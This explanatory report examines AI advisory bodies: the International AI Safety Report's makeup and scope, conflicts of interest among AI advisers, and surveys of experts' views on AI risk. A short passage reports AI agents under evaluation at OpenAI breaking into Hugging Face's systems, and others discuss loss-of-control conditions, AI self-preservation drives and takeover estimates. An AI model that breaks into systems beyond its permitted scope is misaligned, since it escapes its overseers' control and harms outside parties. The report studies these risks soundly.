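| Total | 33 | 30 | 33 |

Some nominees are AI researchers, such as Balaraman Ravindran for India and Nuria Oliver for Spain. Others probably know more about what a ministry can use than about how to test a model for deception. Japan nominated a Sony executive, but the writing team has included nobody from a company in either edition.

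Several of the writers from non-profits work for organisations that focus on the risks of advanced AI, including Apollo Research and SaferAI. But the contributors' views vary. Sayash Kapoor, a writer on both editions, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, argue that AI is a "normal technology". The economist Daron Acemoglu, another senior adviser, expects its economic effects to be modest. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also senior advisers, are among the best-known researchers warning of catastrophe. Bengio chose all of them, including people who disagree with him, but the rules don't require him to give dissenting views much space.

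### The American withdrawal

The US nominee for the 2025 edition was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice still listed an American nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short update from that November, still gave the number of countries as 30.

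By February 2026 the number of nominating countries was 29, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl). All the other countries from the 2025 edition remained, including China, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate only because it includes those three bodies.

Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. The officials may have disliked something in the text, but the decision also fits a wider policy. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States opposed all multilateral efforts to govern AI.

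The report lost little American expertise, since nine of the 33 writers for the 2026 edition worked at US universities and the largest American AI developers reviewed drafts. But it lost a formal link to the US government, which oversees most of those developers. Governments' interest had already been fading. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the organisers relegated discussion of the newly published first edition to a back room, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.

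### The case that it leans towards catastrophe

Critics can point to the narrower scope of the 2026 edition, which dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. The 2025 edition had covered those four subjects as well as more extreme dangers.

This changed how much of the report was devoted to each risk. The sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control filled about 26 of the 96 pages on risks (27%) in 2025, and 22 of 52 (42%) in 2026. The team also changed. Deborah Raji, who studies bias and how to audit AI, and Emma Strubell, who studies AI's environmental impact, wrote for the first edition but not the second.

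Bengio replies that the narrower scope followed extensive consultation and avoids repeating the work of the UN's scientific panel, which covers wider harms. The three sections also became slightly shorter, so their share rose only because the report dropped other subjects. The 2026 edition still covers scams, sexual deepfakes, jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots. But a minister who reads only this report will learn little about biased hiring software, which may be a more immediate problem for her than an AI system that escapes control.

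The chair's powers are a more serious concern. Bengio, as chair, controls the report's scope, writers and wording, and he has strong views. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said in September 2026 that the Council "faces an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. The report is much calmer than the speech, though, which suggests that the other contributors or his own sense of the role restrain him.

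### The case that it understates the danger

The best evidence for the opposite complaint came seven months after the 2026 edition. That summer, AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the UN panel's study of the incident. Bengio said a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

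These closely match the three conditions in the 2026 edition. In February, that edition said researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the relevant abilities in particular laboratory settings, and that models showing such behaviour "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". Readers who relied on that passage would have been badly prepared for what happened in the summer.

However, the two documents define loss of control differently. In the 2026 edition, it means that regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. People stopped the Hugging Face incident, so it doesn't meet that definition. The UN panel's broader definition covers any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel also didn't predict a severe loss of control.

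The report's slow schedule probably explains more of the understatement than any wish to reassure. Work on the 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3. Bengio had to add a note that AI had improved since the experts assessed the risks. The team published two short updates in late 2025 to keep up, but the report still summarises existing research, and researchers need time to study an incident before anyone can cite their work.

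## Does the money behind advisers tilt their advice?

Money probably tilts some of the advice, but nobody has shown that it changed the conclusions of a particular AI adviser. Critics have documented payments, jobs and shareholdings, but have mostly inferred their effect on the advice. In medicine, where researchers have studied the question for decades, company money predicts what experts conclude. There is much less evidence about charitable money.

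One accusation is that philanthropists close to effective altruism paid for fellows and research that pushed Washington to focus on catastrophic risk. The other is that companies shape advice through people who stand to profit from it.

| Case | Documented facts | Critics' inference |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows | Open Philanthropy helped to pay fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies | Lawmakers worried more about catastrophic risk because of them |
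| RAND | Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, and RAND researchers contributed to President Biden's AI order | The money shaped the order |
| David Sacks | He kept AI investments while advising the president, with waivers from the White House | He favoured policies that made him richer |
| President's science council | Heads of AI and chip companies have seats | They will recommend what helps their companies |
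| Jim Hagemann Snabe | He chairs Siemens and advises the European Commission on industrial AI | His advice will favour Siemens |

### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work. It announced its new name in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

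In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington through the Horizon Institute. According to Lazzaro's summary of the findings, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), the three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from regulating existing harms.

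The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* reports that the AI bias researcher Deborah Raji had a different complaint. She thought Open Philanthropy wanted to require companies to get licences for advanced AI, and that this would entrench the few firms able to comply.

Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for Horizon's first class of fellows, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Of this, $11.8 million (39%) came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and $17.4 million (58%) came through three organisations that pass on other people's donations, usually without naming the donors. Moskovitz's real share could therefore be larger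 than 39%, or Horizon could have many other supporters.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told the Chronicle that he had run the fellowship independently from the start. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, also said the foundation was separate from Horizon and had no say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

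Even if both replies are true, they don't settle the matter, since a funder that picks a like-minded organisation doesn't need to pick the fellows itself. Some people in the movement hoped to gain influence this way. Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND, told an effective altruism forum in 2017 that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence", according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*.

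Decisions that a fellow changed are harder to find. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* suggests one possible case. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked if the fellow had helped. National security hawks also want to keep such chips from China, so Banks could easily have proposed the bill without a fellow.

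Horizon's fellows don't all think alike. Horizon had placed nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is good evidence against a party bias, but weaker evidence against a bias towards catastrophic risk, because nobody has published a count of the fellows' views.

### RAND and Biden's AI order

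RAND is a large non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023. It gave another $5.5 million that year. Matheny could decide how to spend both gifts, and Open Philanthropy said he put the smaller one towards a training programme in technology policy and a research fund.

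Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section requiring developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, repeated this in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023.

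RAND's spokesman replied to Politico that the organisation exists to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). In 2025 a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had played "no role" in Biden's executive order, and that RAND's researchers had provided technical analysis because policymakers asked for it.

RAND's influence on the order is therefore much better documented than the fellows' influence on Congress. The evidence that the money caused that influence is weaker, because the larger gift came in the same month as the order, probably too late to pay for much of the research behind it. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI money, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, but neither company ran it.

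In December 2023, the House Science Committee wrote to NIST with a separate worry about how the agency was carrying out its AI work and how research from groups like RAND might influence it, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). Biden's order had told NIST to study how to test AI models, and NIST was setting up the AI Safety Institute. The institute was less than two months old, so the letter was a warning about possible influence rather than evidence that RAND had already changed NIST's tests.

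Cruz went further in July 2024, when he asked four agencies to say who had carried out Biden's order. The White House said agencies had finished more than 100 tasks in 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. He suspected that staff on loan, whose salaries outside donors paid, had done much of the remaining work. But in his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he acknowledged that agencies could have paused other projects or given existing employees extra duties.

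The government couldn't easily check whether he was right. Its auditors had found in 2022 that the central personnel office didn't know how often agencies borrowed staff, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

Ben Buchanan's case shows why it matters who pays an adviser. Matheny, who worked in Biden's White House before he went to RAND, brought Buchanan in on loan from a Georgetown University centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding. Buchanan then helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep. The government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary and benefits every month, according to documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy therefore wasn't subsidising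 his government job, though it had helped to build the centre that made him a candidate for it. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

### Why the law covers shares but not beliefs

The main US conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for executive branch employees, including special government employees, to take a substantial part in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also applies when the interest belongs to a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, or any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. It doesn't cover congressional staff, so it doesn't apply to Horizon's fellows in Senate offices.

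Suppose a researcher at CAISI owns a large number of shares in a company whose model the centre is about to test. She must stay out of the test, sell the shares or get a waiver. If she owns no shares but is convinced that models like this one will escape human control, she can run the test.

She can probably also run the test if she is on loan from an institute that depends on grants from Coefficient Giving, since the law applies only if the test would affect the institute's finances fairly directly. The donor's concern about AI risk doesn't meet that standard, nor does the possibility that an alarming result might help the institute raise money.

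Limiting the rules to financial interests has practical advantages. Officials can put a value on an adviser's shares, and she can sell them, but she can't sell her beliefs, and any adviser who knows the subject will have some. If the law excluded people for their convictions, each administration could also use it to get rid of experts it disagreed with. But under this limit, outsiders can learn very little from a clean ethics record about whether an adviser is open-minded.

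A waiver is a written exemption from the law. To grant one, the official who appointed the employee must normally decide, after full disclosure, that the financial interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the employee's work. Special government employees on FACA committees face an easier test: the government's need for them must outweigh the potential conflict. In both cases, the people who wanted the adviser also judge whether the conflict is serious.

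### The waivers for David Sacks

The White House gave Sacks more than one waiver. The first, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. It let him work on rules for the whole crypto industry despite his financial interests in it. On that wording, he couldn't have worked on a contract or investigation involving only one company in which he had a stake.

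Sacks had sold some large holdings, including shares in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*. The investments included Replit, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*.

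In *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025), a source close to Sacks defended him, saying that Sacks had started selling his interests in about 90 venture capital funds and that Craft now had to clear every AI or crypto deal with White House ethics officials. Those checks could prevent new conflicts, but they don't remove conflicts from investments Craft already had.

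Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. Outsiders can't easily tell if she is right, because the White House's reasoning depended on the size of Sacks's remaining interests and his financial disclosure form wasn't public. The Senate Banking Committee complained in a letter that the form hadn't been released.

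The investments gave Sacks a reason to favour the industry, but he might have given the same advice without them. He had backed technology companies for years, and Trump presumably chose him partly for his views. People who believe in an industry tend to buy shares in it, so the belief may explain both the shares and the advice. The Washington Examiner makes the same point about Open Philanthropy, noting that donors often support people who already agree with them.

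The incentives aren't equal, though. Sacks could personally profit from a looser rule. A Horizon fellow who earned $105,000 in 2023 would not have become richer if Congress had adopted a licensing law, although the law might have helped her career.

### Executives on the science council

Trump's science council includes the heads of Nvidia, AMD and Meta, along with Larry Ellison of Oracle, which rents out computing power, and Michael Dell, whose company sells servers. At least nine of its first 13 members are billionaires, and the corporate chiefs among them are together worth more than $900 billion, according to Scientific American.

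If the council's advice raised their fortunes by 0.1%, they would gain about $900 million, 30 times all the recorded grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. A large part of their wealth, though not all of it, is in companies that make AI, sell chips or run data centres. Two other members run nuclear energy start-ups, and the administration wants to quadruple commercial nuclear power by 2050.

Company executives' interests are at least obvious. An official who asks Nvidia's Jensen Huang about limits on chip sales knows that he sells chips, and can discount his answer. It is much harder for a fellow's boss to discount her advice if the boss doesn't know who funded the charity that pays her.

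However, officials can discount advice only if they have other advice to compare it with. In October 2026, Trump's AI task force asked the council for a report on AI risk, which meant asking several members to judge the dangers of their own products. The finished report will be better evidence of bias than the list of members.

### Siemens's chairman at the European Commission

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI, to advise Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen on how European industry could adopt AI faster. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells AI to factories. Weeks earlier, Siemens had helped weaken the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*.

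Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament questioned the choice. Four campaign groups asked the Commission to cancel the appointment. Their letter, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), quotes Article 11 of the EU's Staff Regulations, which bars officials from dealing with matters in which they have "any personal interest such as to impair" their independence. The article mentions family and financial interests in particular, but its wording is broader than the American law's and could in principle cover other personal interests.

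The Commission replied that Snabe would suspend his work on several boards, including those of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, until his term ended in March 2027. It also promised safeguards for his return to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Cuomo (2026) reported that he could keep the Siemens job but would attend fewer board meetings.

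This is an odd place to draw the line, since Snabe's job is to promote industrial AI and Siemens is the industrial company among the three. The EU's scientific panel is much stricter and bars anyone who works for a company that provides AI systems. The Commission could argue that the panel helps police companies, while Snabe was hired to explain what they need. That would justify hearing from him, but the Commission could have given him an industry seat on the Advisory Forum instead.

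In August the Commission refused on privacy grounds to release documents from its assessment of the conflict of interest, according to Borak (2026) in *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September.

Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, lists the campaigners' other concerns, such as the envoy's board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and at the investment company Temasek. One campaigner said he also owned AI shares worth millions of euros. These are all objections to his appointment, and the campaigners don't identify any advice that he slanted.

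### What studies of funding have found

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with different funders. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. They weren't generally worse on standard measures of quality, so the bias may have come from choices that are harder to spot, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival.

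Ties to industry can matter even more when experts summarise other people's research, as advisory panels do. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

Studies of actual advisory committees have found smaller effects. Lurie and colleagues (2006) looked at 221 meetings of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs. At least one member or consultant had a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings. Without the conflicted members, the votes would often have been less favourable to the drug, but the same side would still have won.

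Pham-Kanter (2014) studied nearly 1,400 members of US Food and Drug Administration drug advisory committees over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the company behind a drug had about 1.5 times the usual odds of voting in that company's favour. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

By that standard, Snabe's position at one company looks more worrying than a portfolio like Craft's, spread over hundreds. But the drug committees judged one company's product at a time, while AI advisers often discuss rules for the whole industry. If a looser rule helps every AI company, someone who has invested in 400 of them has no opposing financial interest to restrain him.

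Less is known about the effect of charity funding. Ridker and Torres (2006) compared trials of heart treatments and found that 67% of those with only company funding favoured the newer treatment, against 49% of those with only non-profit funding. This suggests that trials are less biased when their funders have nothing to sell. However, a heart charity usually doesn't mind which drug wins, while Open Philanthropy believed that advanced AI could be very dangerous, so the study doesn't rule out bias in advice from people it funded.

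Most of these studies also can't show whether money changed the experts' minds or went to experts who already agreed with the funder. The difference matters a lot for an adviser's reputation but less for the government, which hears more from the side with more money in either case.

The sums in AI are large enough for this question to matter. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy gave Horizon and RAND about $27.8 million in 2023. By Lazzaro's account, five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. The charities' money paid for training and research, not lobbying, but it was sizable compared with the companies' lobbying budgets.

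Nobody seems to have tested the Horizon accusation by comparing congressional offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. If the offices with fellows went on to propose many more bills about catastrophic risk than the others, the fellows would be a likely cause.

### When safety money comes from AI companies

The two accusations increasingly concern the same money. Crozier (September 2026) argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were funding organisations that warn about AI. In 2025, Moskovitz had moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The charity can still profit from the stake, although he no longer can personally.

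Another $40 billion a year for AI safety philanthropy may follow, but it depends on two AI companies listing their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Safety researchers would then have more to spend if AI companies did well.

It's unclear which way this would push their advice. Donors with Anthropic shares might welcome rules that only large companies can afford, as Raji feared, or oppose rules that would delay Anthropic's next model. They might also prefer researchers to investigate its rivals. Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The breach was real and deserved an investigation, whoever paid for it. A better test of Redwood's independence would be whether it investigates Anthropic as thoroughly.

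## What does the evidence say about the political and technical leanings of AI advisers?

US advisory committees tend to lean towards the party of the president in office, but nobody seems to have measured the politics of an AI panel. Experts' technical views are better documented. Some prominent researchers think AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, and others put the chance near zero. Panels include both worried experts and doubters, but few members have published an estimate of the risk. At least five people have roles in more than one of the three main international bodies, so a warning from all three is weaker evidence than three independent warnings would be.

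### How to measure political leaning

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign donations | Researchers look up which candidates and parties members give money to | People who don't donate, and most foreigners |
| Party registration | Researchers look up members in voter records | Independents, and people who have changed their views but not their registration |
| Surveys | Researchers ask members about their party or opinions | People who don't reply or aren't frank |
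| Public statements | Researchers read members' articles, speeches and open letters | Members who rarely speak in public |

Campaign donations are the most popular measure in the United States because the records are public and go back decades. They would be almost useless for the UN and EU panels, because each has only two American members and US law bars most foreigners from donating to American campaigns.

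All four measures can also be misleading about what someone thinks about AI. A member who has given money to Democrats for 20 years may have done so because of their views on abortion or taxes.

### US committees lean towards the president's party

The largest study of advisers' politics is Feinstein and Hemel's *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* (2020). They drew a random sample of 2,500 people who had served on US advisory committees between 1997 and 2017, and looked for them in a database of campaign donations. The database scores each donor from about –2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), and donors who support similar candidates get similar scores.

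Committee members leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones. Moving from Barack Obama to a president like George W. Bush made the average new appointee about 0.6 points more conservative. That is roughly the distance between Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator. This swing occurred even though FACA required fair balance throughout the period.

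Feinstein and Hemel think presidents' appointees use committees to get around career staff who disagree with them. Agencies with liberal staff held about 14 more policy committee meetings a year under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones, a large difference given that the average agency held 24.

The study's main weakness is that only 1,081 of the 2,500 members (43%) had donated often enough to get a score. The other 57% may be less partisan, or they may not give money to politicians. The share of donors also varied, from 22% of the Transportation Department's advisers to 71% of those at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

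The data also end in 2017, five years before the National AI Advisory Committee got its first members. If AI committees follow the usual pattern, Trump's science council is probably to the right of Biden's, but the study can't show by how much, or whether they would disagree about the dangers of AI.

### American scientists mostly donate to Democrats

Federal election records show a strong lean away from Republicans among the scientists from whom governments choose many of their advisers. Between 1984 and 2000, Republicans received about 40% of the money that university employees gave to candidates and parties. By 2021 their share had fallen to less than 10%, and to about 5% of the money given by professors.

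Scientists in industry have also moved away from Republicans. At ten large energy companies, the share of scientists' and engineers' donations that went to Republicans fell from about 50% in 2008–2012 to 10% in 2018–2020. Executives at these companies were about five times as likely as the scientists and engineers to give to Republicans in the 2020 election cycle. If technology companies are similar, a government that appoints chief executives instead of heads of research will also get a more Republican panel. But energy has long been a conservative industry, so the gap may be smaller in technology.

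Scientists are less politically uniform than their donations suggest. In a 2009 Pew survey, 55% of American scientists called themselves Democrats, 32% independents and 6% Republicans. Few of those independents appear in the donation records, because third parties get only about 1% of scientists' political donations.

An official who picked American academics purely on merit would therefore probably end up with a mostly Democratic panel, so a lopsided panel is not proof of political selection. Republicans who distrust such panels are right about how the members vote, whether or not they are right about the advice.

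Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of the people on AI panels. The general figures for scientists are a poor substitute, because many AI advisers are lawyers, executives or campaigners, and most members of the international panels aren't American.

### The two parties cite different research

Politics also affects what happens to advice after experts give it. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined documents from 1995 to 2021, including about 49,000 from congressional committees and 191,000 from 121 ideological think tanks.

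Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific papers as those from Republican-controlled committees. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

The two sides also rarely cited the same papers. Of the papers that congressional documents cited at least twice, 31% had citations from both parties. Furnas and colleagues would have expected 59% if party had made no difference. Differences in the issues the parties work on don't fully explain the gap. Furnas and colleagues also compared two think-tank documents on the minimum wage, one from the left and one from the right. The left-leaning one mostly cited research on who gains and loses from a higher minimum wage, while the right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs. The two documents cited 62 papers in total and had one in common.

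The study measures how politicians use science, not what scientists believe, and it doesn't cover AI. But parties could easily use a report on AI risk in the same way. One party might cite its chapter on biological weapons and the other its chapter on economic benefits, even if the experts who wrote it had no political leaning.

### How dangerous do experts think AI is?

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, regularly surveys the same group of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. The group started with 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey from May and June 2026.

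For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own.

An older study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people because they disagreed about that risk. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

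| Study | Outcome | By when | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (median expert) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
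| Saeri and colleagues | AI with dangerous capabilities causes catastrophic harm, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses | Late 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, older study | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% in the worried group, 0.12% among the sceptics |

Losing $100 billion would be terrible, but natural disasters have caused losses that large, and losing a tenth of humanity would be far worse. Because these outcomes are so different, someone who wants to make experts sound alarmed or relaxed can pick whichever number suits them.

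Even so, the Delphi experts seem more worried than the institute's. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15.5% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave higher chances of harm by late 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone (21.5%) and from competition in an AI race alone (16.6%), even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

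Part of the gap may come from how the studies combine answers, since a few very high estimates raise an average but hardly affect a median. Saeri and colleagues also counted harms that are hard to price, such as a global collapse of democracy, and they admit that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. People who study AI risk may also have been keener to take part in a long survey about it.

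Single figures also don't show how much the experts disagree. In the institute's first report, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. In the older study, the worried group's estimate was more than 160 times that of the sceptics.

### When do they expect human-level AI?

In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published on AI, the median forecast for human-level AI was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In an earlier survey, the median was 2061. Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

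The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer figures, from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the useful desk work they do, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's best guess for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

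The range shows how unsure a typical expert is, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI by 2039. Their individual forecasts could be spread much more widely than the range.

The same experts may also have underestimated how fast AI will progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. While the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. Most of the progress the experts expected over nearly eight months had already happened.

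### Why do experts disagree?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people will be able to control or switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself.

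AI safety researchers stood out from everyone else. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the groups gave these average answers:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
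| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

A panel of safety researchers would therefore probably think the danger much greater than a panel of other academics would. The academics and industry respondents weren't dismissive, though. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought such risks were overstated.

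The third row also shows that safety researchers were more confident than the others that existing methods could lead to AGI, so some of the dispute is about how far the technology will advance rather than how dangerous AGI would be.

Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated.

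But the correlation was weak (–0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence than people who think the worry is silly. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and found no clear effect on their opinions. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, reading about the risks should have changed more minds, though one short text is a weak test.

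The sample is another problem. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers. Most of those ten came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so they may not be typical of safety researchers.

### Where do panel members fall in this range?

Field cites Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun as the two extremes of opinion. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers it practically zero. Neither is on the EU's scientific panel or listed as a contributor in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

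Few advisers have given a numerical estimate of the risk from AI. Paul Christiano, who has, is more worried than the typical expert but not an outlier. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%, which is close to the worried group's 20% in the older forecasting study. It is also at or above the 10% chance that the institute's median expert gives for a deadly catastrophe if progress is rapid.

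Most other advisers have made only public statements, which are hard to convert into probabilities. In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could sign that whether they thought the risk was 1% or 50%.

Bengio is clearly worried about AI's risks, but contributors to the safety report he chairs include Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a "normal technology". The report therefore draws on much of the range of opinion, although nobody has counted how many of its contributors are in each camp.

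Less is known about the EU panel. Four of its members, including chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and vice-chair Nicolas Moës, co-wrote the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The study gathered its answers anonymously, so outsiders can't tell from it what any of the four thinks. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote a 2014 paper about how people have long predicted that AGI is 15 to 25 years away. He is probably more skeptical of new predictions because he has studied how often such predictions fail, but that doesn't show how worried he is about AI.

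### Who sits on more than one body?

At least five people have formal roles in two or more of the UN panel, the EU panel and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report:

| Person | UN panel | EU panel | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-chair | Member | Chair |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Member | – | Senior adviser |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | – | Member | Chapter lead |
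| Charlotte Stix | – | Member | Writer |
| Fredrik Heintz | – | Member | Senior adviser |

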